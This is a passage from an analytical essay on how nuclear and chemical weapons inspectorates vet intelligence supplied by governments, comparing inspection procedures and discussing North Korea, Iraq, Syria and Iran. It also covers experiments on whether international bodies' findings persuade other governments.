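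The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Article IX does not provide for a hearing before this vote, and the Council's discussions are not allowed to delay the inspectors.

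The accused state defends itself mainly during the inspection, which can last up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. The state has both a right and a duty to show that it is complying. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access.

Every member receives the final report, along with assessments by the accuser and the accused. The Council then reviews whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its rights, and both parties may take part. If the accuser did abuse its rights, the Council must consider whether to make it pay some of the cost.

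### On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) contains the full text. Article IV of the treaty would allow any member to request an inspection on another member's territory, or in places outside any country's control, such as the high seas.

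The treaty is more specific about evidence than the chemical weapons rules are. An accuser may use data from the treaty's international monitoring stations, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. It may also use "relevant technical information" from national technical means, as long as it obtained the information in keeping with international law. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis explaining the American view of the treaty, says national technical means include reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and a country's own ground stations.

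This rule was a compromise. Some governments wanted to exclude national technical means because they expected the countries with the best equipment to use it selectively. The United States insisted on including them. The reluctant governments then added a reference to "respect for the sovereignty of States", which the United States believed changed nothing.

The rule covers information from instruments but does not mention informants or stolen papers, so a government with only an agent's report probably could not make a valid request. If the IAEA had a similar rule, neither the alleged studies nor the archive Israel stole could have triggered an inspection without supporting technical data.

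An accuser must specify roughly where and when the suspected explosion took place and provide all the data behind its request. The Director-General forwards the request to the accused state within six hours and to every other member within 24. The Director-General also immediately asks the accused state for an explanation, which it must provide within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so even a reply at the deadline should leave the Council most of a day to consider it. Both governments may speak at the Council's meeting but not vote.

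At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must approve the inspection. According to FAS, negotiators argued over whether inspections should go ahead unless the Council stops them (a "red-light" system) or only if the Council approves them (a "green-light" system). The treaty uses a green-light system but sets the threshold below the two-thirds majority some countries wanted. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the Council for a time.

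The inspectors would report facts and leave the conclusions to governments. According to FAS, the treaty's Technical Secretariat has no authority to say whether a state has complied with the basic ban. The IAEA's Secretariat, by contrast, draws a conclusion about every country with a safeguards agreement.

### Procedures that states have barely used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. When reports of chemical attacks came from Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission instead. Governments have used the milder procedure for asking questions, as in October 2021, when 45 countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, but mostly with questions of its own.

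Nobody can request a test-ban inspection until the treaty takes effect, so inspectors have only been able to practise. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports that they had practised inspections and planned another exercise for 2025, but that the consultation and clarification procedure, which gives an accused state a chance to reply, had received far less attention. This is a notable gap for anyone who admires the treaty for offering that chance.

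Rauf and Kelley were therefore recommending methods with almost no practical record. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, so the lack of such inspections does not prove that the method is bad. But governments may also avoid requesting them for fear of accusing another state openly, exposing their intelligence or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Governments do use the IAEA's informal channel, despite its serious faults.

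### What happened in the Lubanga case

A promise of secrecy can conflict with a fair hearing, as a dispute at the International Criminal Court shows. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, was due to go on trial in June 2008 for using child soldiers. The prosecutor had more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, but had obtained them in confidence, most of them from the United Nations.

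The court's statute allowed the prosecutor to promise confidentiality for material that he used only to find other evidence, much like Rule 70 at the Yugoslavia tribunal. It also required him to give the accused any evidence that suggested innocence. He could not do both, because the suppliers would not let him show the documents to the defence, or in most cases even to the judges. On 13 June the judges halted the case because they did not think Lubanga could get a fair trial. They later ordered Lubanga's release.

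In October the appeals judges reversed the release order but upheld the halt. They ruled that the court had to respect the prosecutor's promises, but that judges must be able to read the documents and decide whether the accused needed them. The suppliers then agreed to let the judges see everything, and the trial began in January 2009. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

The IAEA is not a criminal court, but ElBaradei faced a similar conflict when he wanted to give Iran copies of documents that their supplier would not release. The solution in Lubanga's case was to let someone independent read the secret material on behalf of the accused. The IAEA has nobody in that role, since the Secretariat investigates and the Board is made up of governments. A small panel of outsiders with security clearance could examine the original documents, question the supplier and give the accused state a summary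 that does not expose the source.

Intelligence services might refuse to cooperate, since they have more to lose than the United Nations did. In that case, the Secretariat could still use their information to decide where to inspect, but not as evidence in a report to the Board. This would give the accused more protection when it faces sanctions, without delaying the first inspection.

### Would open hearings work?

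Rauf and Kelley's proposal, like Russia's, would probably reduce how much intelligence governments share, because of the disclosure dilemma. The loss would be greatest for evidence from informants and smaller for satellite images, which the United States was willing to show the Board. Openness is easier under the test-ban treaty because much of the evidence would come from monitoring stations whose data all members already receive.

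A hearing would also give the accused more time to alter a suspect site, as Iran did at Parchin. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors go in before any hearing, which largely avoids this problem.

Governments on a political council may also protect their allies. At the OPCW, an accused state would need 31 members to stop an inspection, so a few allies would not be enough. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 members could block an inspection by not voting for it.

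The voting rule can decide whether an inspection goes ahead. In June 2025, 19 of the Board's 35 members voted to find Iran in non-compliance. If approving an inspection took the same proportion of votes as under the test-ban treaty, 21 members would have to vote in favor, so 19 would have been too few. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop the inspection. Members might have voted differently on an inspection than on a finding, but friends of an accused state would clearly prefer the test-ban rule.

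| Option | Who sees the evidence | When the accused replies | How an inspection is decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA practice | Selected Secretariat staff | When the Secretariat asks questions | The Secretariat asks for access; the Board can demand it | No outside check on the Secretariat's judgement |
| Chemical weapons challenge | Council, Director-General and accused | Mainly during and after the inspection | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members object | No known use |
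| Test-ban inspection | All members | Before the vote | 30 of 51 members must approve | Exposes evidence; allies can block it |
| Rauf and Kelley's proposal | Board and accused | At a Board meeting | By consensus, or by vote | Exposes evidence; gives the accused a warning |
| Cleared outside panel | A few independent experts | After receiving a summary | As at the IAEA now | Suppliers may refuse |

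The Board would also have to agree on new rules, which could be difficult. Findlay (2012) found in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* that political divisions between developed and developing countries had sharpened in the IAEA's governing bodies, especially over compliance and verification. Rockwood writes that some members used the debate over the state-level concept to question measures that had been in place since the early 1990s. Negotiations over intelligence could give them another chance to weaken the inspectors.

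The Secretariat could make some improvements without waiting for the Board. For example, Maslov and Ustinov want it to describe in detail how it filters and corroborates information, and it could do much of this without naming any supplier.

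## Can inspectors tell true intelligence from false?

Supporters of the confidential channel count on inspectors to separate true accusations from false ones, while critics who call it laundering doubt that they often do so. The best evidence comes from four countries where intelligence agencies pointed inspectors to documents or buildings: North Korea in 1992 and 1993, Iraq before the 2003 invasion, Syria from 2008 and Iran from 2018. Inspectors did well when they could measure nuclear material themselves or compare a suspicious document with genuine ones. They learned much less when the accused government kept them out.

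### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspectors began taking samples that month at a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. By July their results contradicted the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the history of the fuel it had supposedly come from nor the waste. If North Korea had processed the fuel in a single campaign, as it said, the plutonium and the waste should have had matching mixtures of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight). In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training video transcript from an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalled that Blix had described the plutonium and waste as two gloves that did not fit.

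The American satellite images then showed the IAEA where to look for more waste. The former official said that analysts identified a suspected waste site in North Korea by comparing it with one in Iraq, because Russia had supplied both. Later images showed the North Korean site covered with earth, grass and newly planted trees.

On 11 and 14 September 1992, North Korea briefly admitted IAEA officials to two sites at its Nyongbyon research centre that the agency suspected of holding waste. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-storey building under military control, and the IAEA later learned that it probably had another level below ground. In January 1993 North Korea refused a second visit, partly because the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA's team replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not ignore what it knew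 about the sites.

Blix asked for a special inspection on 9 February, and the Board backed him on 25 February. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the Board gave North Korea three months to comply, but the IAEA report describes Blix returning to the Board within one month. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, about nine months after the first discrepancies.

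This was quick, but the inspectors had tested only part of the case. The Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal to provide access and information, and nobody sampled the two suspected stores. In 1994 the United States and North Korea made a deal that postponed any visit by at least five years, and the deal collapsed before inspectors visited. The American reading of the images was probably correct, but inspectors never confirmed it.

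### How environmental sampling works

Working with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles of the material on floors, walls and ventilation ducts. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to laboratories. Technicians there pick out individual particles and measure their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts atoms by weight.

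In natural uranium, about 0.7 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A higher share means someone has enriched the uranium, and a lower share means it is depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment. A particle's chemical form can also show whether it came from ordinary rock or from processed uranium.

Laboratories can also estimate when someone last purified a sample of plutonium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is roughly

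t = (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R).

This ignores the much slower decay of americium. A ratio of 0.05 gives an age of about one year, 0.10 about two years and 0.15 almost three. If a country claims to have separated plutonium only once but its samples have three different ages, the claim must be false.

North Korea let inspectors wipe surfaces at its plant before it was obliged to. The former official in the PNNL video thought the North Koreans had not known how much the technique could reveal, and had found out later "with great anguish".

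A sample provides a check that a document cannot, because it comes from the accused state's own building and the accuser has little control over the result. Several laboratories can repeat the measurement, and the IAEA can publish it without exposing an informant.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something, especially after a clean-up. Suppose a tip about hidden uranium has an even chance of being true. If it is true, sampling a site that has not been cleaned up will find processed uranium nine times in ten. If it is false, stray contamination will still produce a positive result one time in 50. A positive result raises the probability that the tip is true to 98 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to 9 per cent.

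Now suppose workers have scrubbed the site, so sampling would find uranium in only four out of ten cases where the intelligence is true. A positive result still raises the probability to 95 per cent, but a negative one lowers it only to 38 per cent. Scrubbing therefore helps a guilty state but also makes it harder for an innocent one to clear its name.

Sampling has other limits too. Particles can arrive on second-hand equipment, and they cannot show what anyone meant to do with the material.

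### Forged letters and empty sites in Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while UNMOVIC, a separate United Nations commission under Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. Much of the intelligence both groups received was wrong.

The best-known example was a set of documents about an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The United States gave the IAEA its copies of the documents in February. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), American officials cautioned that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims.

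ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic", so the check had taken at most about a month. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he explained that his staff had compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. They had also questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger and consulted outside experts. Sources told CNN (2003) that the signature of Niger's president looked "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister 14 years earlier.

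The CIA did not dispute the conclusion. A month later, the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called the documents forged but added that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

The episode is good evidence that the IAEA doesn't approve whatever powerful members give it. But the forger was careless, and Niger could supply genuine letters for comparison. The IAEA had no similar collection of genuine Iranian weapons papers to check the alleged studies against.

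Inspectors also investigated high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which some governments suspected were for enrichment centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets. It gave the IAEA design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and inspectors interviewed the people involved. They learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Engineers and committees then changed the tolerances as the project ran into trouble. This explained the precision that had made the tubes look suspicious, and the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges.

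Inspectors in Iraq found little at the places intelligence agencies named. In January 2003, the Associated Press article *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* said that inspectors had visited 13 sites identified by American and British intelligence and had reported no signs of revived weapons work. Britain gave them leads on 19 sites, based on about 30 pieces of intelligence from human sources and satellites. UNMOVIC visited seven, examined part of another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

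Blix told the Security Council in February that one tip had led to documents about enriching uranium with lasers. ElBaradei's staff found nothing in them that changed their earlier conclusions about the programme. Blix also said that fruitless visits had been useful in showing that banned items were absent, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. By June he was more critical, saying in an interview quoted in Penketh's *Blix* (2003) that inspectors had found something at only three of the many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and that none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. He had wondered what the rest of the intelligence was like if this was the best.

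In addition to using tips, IAEA staff carried out 237 inspections at about 148 places in Iraq and took 91 samples in a survey of the country's main waterways. The sampling was sensitive enough to detect radioactive substances that Iraq was legitimately using in medicine, which made the lack of evidence for secret nuclear work more meaningful.

By 17 March, when inspections stopped, the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It had worked for less than four months and had not finished its assessment, but searches after the invasion found no revived programme either. Conditions during the inspections were unusually favourable, because Iraq faced a threat of invasion and gave the IAEA access to every site the agency requested, including presidential compounds and private homes.

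### The bombed building in Syria

In Syria the intelligence was correct, but inspectors received it too late to examine the building intact. Israel bombed the site at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and by the end of October large-scale clearing and levelling had removed or buried the remains. On 2 June 2008 ElBaradei told the Board that the IAEA had received information that the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

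Inspectors visited later that month and found a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. This was a poor explanation, because uranium weapons normally use depleted uranium, which a laboratory can distinguish from natural uranium.

Syria maintained that the building had been a non-nuclear military installation but supplied no documents to prove it. The IAEA also wanted to visit three places it thought were connected with the site. Syria stopped answering the agency's letters in August 2009, according to NTI, an American research and advocacy group.

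In May 2011, after three years, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria in non-compliance. Amano called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment", based on all the information it had. The particles contradicted Syria's account, but they did not by themselves prove that the building was a reactor.

The investigation then made little progress until the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In September 2025 the IAEA reported finding processed uranium in samples that inspectors had taken the year before at places linked to Dair Alzour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about an undeclared store of nuclear material, and inspectors visited it in August.

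Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour had also exposed cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. The IAEA confirmed its earlier view that the site had been a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, and inspectors saw large quantities of graphite stored elsewhere. On 9 September the Board ended Syria's non-compliance by consensus.

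The intelligence about the reactor and the IAEA's 2011 assessment were therefore both correct, but confirming them took 18 years and a change of government. Inspectors also did not find the fuel on their own. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected storage site for two years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Syria disclosed the material after Israel threatened to bomb the storage site.

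The purpose of the reactor is less certain. Grossi said that it was "almost completed" and of a type that could efficiently produce material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that one related site was meant partly for "planned reprocessing activities". Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, so this makes a weapons purpose more plausible but does not prove it.

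### Iran after the archive

The archive that Israel stole in 2018 gave the IAEA more documents supplied by a government hostile to Iran. Israeli intelligence was more useful this time because it also helped direct inspectors to places they could sample.

The first was a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, which Netanyahu named in his speech to the UN General Assembly that September. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more places, near Marivan and Varamin. Iran refused for about seven months, until after the Board's vote in June. Inspectors visited the sites in August and September and found uranium particles at both, although the suspected activities dated from the early 2000s.

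The fourth place was Lavisan-Shian, the former home of the Physics Research Centre, where Iran had demolished the buildings. The IAEA had sampled soil and vegetation there in 2004 and found no nuclear material, but warned that the demolition would make any material very difficult to detect.

In November 2024 the Board asked the IAEA for "a comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material, including a full account of Iran's cooperation. The IAEA delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It concluded that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and assessed that these places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Marivan was no longer an outstanding issue because the IAEA had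 accepted in 2023 that Iran's explanation for the particles there was possible.

Iran said that information fabricated by Israel had shaped the report, according to IRNA's *Tehran* (2025). Fabricated information cannot explain the uranium that the IAEA's own inspectors collected, unless someone planted it. The complaint is stronger against the conclusion that the sites were part of a structured programme, because particles cannot show who ran a site or gave the orders. The IAEA also had to rely on documents and other information to reach that conclusion.

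The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, about seven years after Israel obtained the archive and the day before Israel attacked. Laboratory work took up only a small part of those years, and much of the rest was spent on disputes over access and unsatisfactory explanations.

Someone could forge a drawing of a warhead, but would have struggled to guess which disused Iranian sites still contained processed uranium. The samples therefore support the claims about nuclear material at those sites, but they do not prove that every document in the archive is authentic.

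### Weapons claims that no sample confirmed

The allegations about possible military dimensions (PMD) that were most specific to a bomb were mostly the hardest to check with samples. Drawings of a missile's re-entry vehicle, computer models, plans for a test site and an order to stop work leave no traces of uranium. The IAEA relied on documents and reports from member states for the test preparations, the firing system and the order to stop work.

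Other kinds of checks applied to the computer modelling and the missile workshops. Inspectors took samples at Parchin, but too late to determine what had happened there. A neutron source could also leave traces, because some designs use a uranium compound, but the IAEA's evidence of such a source came from member states.

Sampling has therefore done much more to support the claim that Iran hid nuclear material than the claim that it designed a particular weapon. The designs may well be genuine, but the evidence for them still comes mainly from documents.

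### Tips that nobody hears about

| Case | Tip | Independent test | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | American images of two disguised structures thought to hold waste | Isotope measurements of plutonium and waste | Declaration false; suspected stores never sampled | About nine months from first discrepancies to finding |
| Iraq: Niger documents | Papers describing a uranium sale | Comparison with genuine letters from Niger | Forgeries | About a month |
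| Iraq: named sites | American and British leads | Visits, searches and sampling | A few finds, but no weapons of mass destruction | Less than four months |
| Syria | Information that a bombed building was a reactor | Uranium particles, then excavation and the reactor's fuel | "Very likely" in 2011, confirmed in 2026 | Three years to the finding, 18 to confirmation |
| Iran | Stolen archive and other Israeli information | Samples from undeclared places | Undeclared uranium; weapon designs not directly confirmed | About seven years |

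The inspectors' record in these cases is good, but the cases are a biased sample. A tip is most likely to become public if it leads to a finding of non-compliance, or if a government has already used it in a public argument, as with the Niger documents. A tip that leads nowhere is less likely to become public because the supplier wants to avoid embarrassment, the IAEA has promised confidentiality, and the suspected state may never learn that anyone accused it.

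The public record could give a misleading picture of how many tips are true. Suppose governments send the IAEA 100 tips, of which 30 are true. Inspectors confirm 20 of the true tips, which become public, but fail to confirm the other ten, which stay unknown to outsiders. They reject all 70 false tips, but only five of those rejections become public. Outsiders will see 25 cases and conclude that 80 per cent of tips are true, when the real figure is 30 per cent.

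Mistakes in the other direction are also hard to discover. If inspectors accept a false tip, the tip may count as a success for years, because few people believe a closed government's denials. Outsiders know the answers in Iraq and Syria mainly because both governments fell. The same test has not been possible in Iran or North Korea.

Iraq provides the closest thing to a full record of the tips inspectors checked, including those that proved wrong, and most of the leads there produced nothing. But Iraq is a poor guide to how often tips are usually wrong, because several governments had badly misjudged its weapons programmes. The IAEA has not said how much third-party information it has rejected. It could publish how many tips it received, tested and rejected over several years without naming the suppliers or the suspects.

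## Does a neutral name persuade other governments?

Even a correct finding has little effect unless other governments believe it, and they may not trust an inspectorate more than they trust the state that supplied the intelligence. Supporters of the confidential channel and critics who call it laundering both assume that governments do, and disagree only about whether that trust is deserved. The evidence for this assumption is weaker than either side suggests.

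### Why an endorsement carries information

In 1990 the United States could have driven Iraq out of Kuwait without the United Nations, but it sought the Security Council's approval at every stage. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, explains why by comparing the Council to a committee of the US Congress. Other legislators learn little when a committee of a bill's supporters approves it, but they learn more if the committee includes sceptics who could have stopped it.

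The Security Council has 15 members with different interests. To authorize force, it needs nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members. A coalition of allies is a much weaker test, because its members already agree with the state that leads it.

According to Thompson, an international organization's approval reaches two audiences. Foreign leaders want to know how far a powerful state intends to go. By accepting delay, bargaining and scrutiny, the state shows that its aims are limited, since a more aggressive state would refuse them. Ordinary citizens know less and have little reason to study the matter, so they judge the policy by the endorsement, which makes it easier for their leaders to help. In 1991, almost 40 countries sent personnel to the coalition against Iraq.

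Thompson assumes that foreign leaders know as much about security questions as the organization does. With secret intelligence they often don't, because most governments have no satellites over Iran or agents inside its ministries. An inspectorate could therefore tell leaders something new as well as reassure their voters.

The political scientist Terrence Chapman added that how much the public learns from an approval or an objection depends on who gives it. As Matsumura and Tago (2019) summarize his argument in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, the public learns nothing when a habitual opponent objects, because it expected the objection. It learns more when that opponent approves or a friend objects, because it didn't expect either.

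The same reasoning shows why an endorsement from a captured organization, one that the accuser controls or can reliably influence, is weak evidence. Suppose an audience thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that an independent organization would endorse 80 per cent of true accusations and 20 per cent of false ones. A captured organization would endorse nearly all accusations, true or false, and one that dislikes the accuser would endorse very few.

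| Organization | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Captured by the accuser | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Hostile to the accuser | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The captured organization's endorsement raises belief by only three points. The figures are invented, but they show why a record of refusals is valuable. The IAEA's rejection of American and British claims about Iraq in 2003 made its later support for claims about Iran more persuasive. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the United Nations, argued in the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The Significance of the November 2011 IAEA Report* that the world might listen if an agency that had been "dovish" on Iraq became "hawkish" on Iran. Gold wanted tougher sanctions, but a critic of the IAEA could accept his reasoning.

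Whether an endorsement persuades a government depends more on whether that government believes the organization is independent than on whether it is. A government convinced that the Director General takes orders from Washington will treat his endorsement like the one in the second row, even if he is completely independent.

### What the experiments found

No published experiment appears to compare an inspectorate's finding with the same accusation from a national intelligence agency. The nearest direct comparison is a January 2003 opinion poll, cited by Thompson, in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the United Nations over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. But the poll asked about a disagreement, whereas an inspectorate that passes on a state's intelligence is agreeing with that state.

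*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim 2025) tested that kind of agreement with a different organization, the International Criminal Court. In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that side firmly with neither the West nor Russia. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, another read the same accusation from the court, and a control group read no accusation.

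On average, people who read the American accusation became less convinced that Russian leaders were guilty and less willing to support measures against Russia. The court's accusation had almost no average effect on beliefs about guilt, but it did significantly better than the American one.

The overall averages combine shifts in opposite directions. Among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, the average estimate of guilt was about 62 out of 100 in the control group and 65 among those who read the court's accusation. Among people who distrusted the court and had already thought Russia guilty, it was 77 in the control group and 74 among those who read the accusation. Neither change is quite statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes is.

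Chaudoin and Lim explain the pattern with a formula. If a listener thinks an accusation has probability π of being true, and remembers the source being right α times and wrong β times, the accusation changes the probability to

πα ÷ (πα + (1 − π)β).

Someone who is 60 per cent confident that an accusation is true, and remembers its source being right seven times out of ten, becomes 78 per cent confident after hearing it. If they remember the source being right only three times out of ten, their confidence falls to 39 per cent. Under this model, an accusation lowers a listener's confidence only when the listener thinks the source is wrong more often than right.

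The accusations also changed opinions of the accusers. Trust in the court rose by about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while trust in the United States fell by about 1.5. Chaudoin and Lim conclude that the United States would do better to send such messages through international organizations. Their results support this advice mainly as a way to avoid doing harm, since the court persuaded few people. The war in Ukraine was already well known, so a claim about an unknown building in the desert might persuade more people.

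Another experiment came closer to an inspectorate's work because it mentioned physical evidence. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked roughly 2,800 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. Some participants read that the government denied the charge, and some of those then read that a United Nations expert body had confirmed it.

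The denial reduced support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The expert body's reply cancelled the effect. When the accused government instead admitted the act but offered an excuse, such as a terrorist threat, the reply restored only part of the lost support. This suggests that an international body is better at establishing what happened than at settling whether it was justified.

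Morse and Pratt also told some participants that critics had accused the United Nations of bias. This made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the theory about captured organizations. But one sentence of criticism may be too little to change people's views of the United Nations, and the experiment was too small to detect minor effects. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), a book based partly on an experiment in Germany, Britain and the United States, gives more reason for concern. It found that member governments and campaign groups influenced people's views of an international organization more than the organization's own statements did. An inspectorate under attack from a member state may therefore struggle to defend its reputation.

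In Japan, Matsumura and Tago tested Chapman's idea about surprises using a hypothetical American intervention in the Middle East. They found that an unexpected British or French veto reduced support for the intervention, whereas earlier Japanese research had found no such effect from Russian and Chinese vetoes. The surprise veto made people see the intervention as less legal and less legitimate, but did not change how many casualties they expected or how long they thought the fighting would last.

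These participants were mostly ordinary citizens, who do not decide how their governments vote at the IAEA. Busby, Kafura and colleagues pointed out in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) that researchers had paid little attention to the people who make foreign policy. Morse and Pratt repeated their experiment with 285 officials from foreign and defence ministries and similar bodies, and got broadly the same results. But they contacted about 22,000 people through LinkedIn to get those answers, and more than half of the officials were American.

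*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* examined how endorsements from political parties, intelligence agencies and independent non-governmental groups affected Americans' confidence in claims about who was responsible for cyberattacks. A similar experiment that included an international inspectorate would test the assumption directly.

### Sanctions after the 2011 report

Jenkins says the IAEA's 2011 report led Europe to impose sanctions on Iran and Asian countries to comply with American ones. The dates fit his claim about Europe. The report came out on 8 November 2011, and within two weeks Britain had cut its financial sector's ties with Iranian banks and France had proposed an oil embargo. On 23 January 2012 the European Union agreed to ban imports of Iranian oil and freeze the assets of Iran's central bank. The EU's legal decision referred to the IAEA's findings.

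The embargo also had causes other than the report. The European Union had already imposed broad financial and energy sanctions in July 2010. On 29 November 2011 a crowd stormed the British embassy in Tehran, which hardened European opinion. Some governments also hoped that an embargo would discourage Israel from attacking Iran. The report probably affected the timing of the embargo and gave reluctant members a reason to accept it.

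Jenkins is less convincing about Asia. On 31 December 2011 President Obama signed a law that threatened foreign banks with exclusion from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could get exemptions for their banks by buying significantly less Iranian oil. Japan received one in March 2012, and India, South Korea and China followed in June. India and China said publicly that they did not accept unilateral sanctions, but their banks needed dollars whether or not their governments believed the IAEA.

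The Security Council, which included Iran's most important defenders, did not adopt any new sanctions after the report. In the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs paper, Gold had doubted that the new information would produce enough agreement for decisive measures, even though he recalled that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, always asked his colleagues for proof that Iran had a military programme.

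### Thirteen years of Board votes

Votes on the IAEA's Board provide a more direct measure of governments' reactions, although the resolutions asked for different things.

| Date | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Expressed deep and increasing concern | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2020 | Called on Iran to open two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| June 2022 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 |
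| November 2022 | Said it was essential and urgent that Iran explain them | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |

The 2025 resolution received 13 fewer votes than the one in 2011, even though by then the IAEA had its own uranium samples as well as other governments' documents. If evidence had determined the votes, support should have grown.

The 2011 resolution drew more support partly because it demanded little. Russia and China helped negotiate the text, which set no deadline and did not refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia could vote for it while criticizing the report behind it. A finding of non-compliance is a more serious step, and in 2025 some members may have worried that it would help justify new sanctions or a military attack. The Board's membership also changes every year, so some of the lost votes belonged to different countries.

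The shift in Russian and Chinese votes is easier to interpret. Both countries supported the resolution in 2011 and opposed all four later ones in the table. In the meantime, the United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran, and by 2022 Russia was at war with Ukraine, which had Western support. These changes explain the shift better than anything inspectors found.

By Chapman's reasoning, other governments now learn very little from a Russian or Chinese vote against a resolution, and more from the votes of countries between the two camps. Azerbaijan, India, Mongolia, Niger, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand abstained in June 2020, according to Maslov and Ustinov. Two years later, when inspectors had uranium particles from the two sites and the Board was asking only for an explanation, abstentions fell from seven to three. We would expect this drop if physical evidence persuades undecided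 governments, but two votes cannot establish that it does, and the Board's membership had changed between them.

### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. The British government blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

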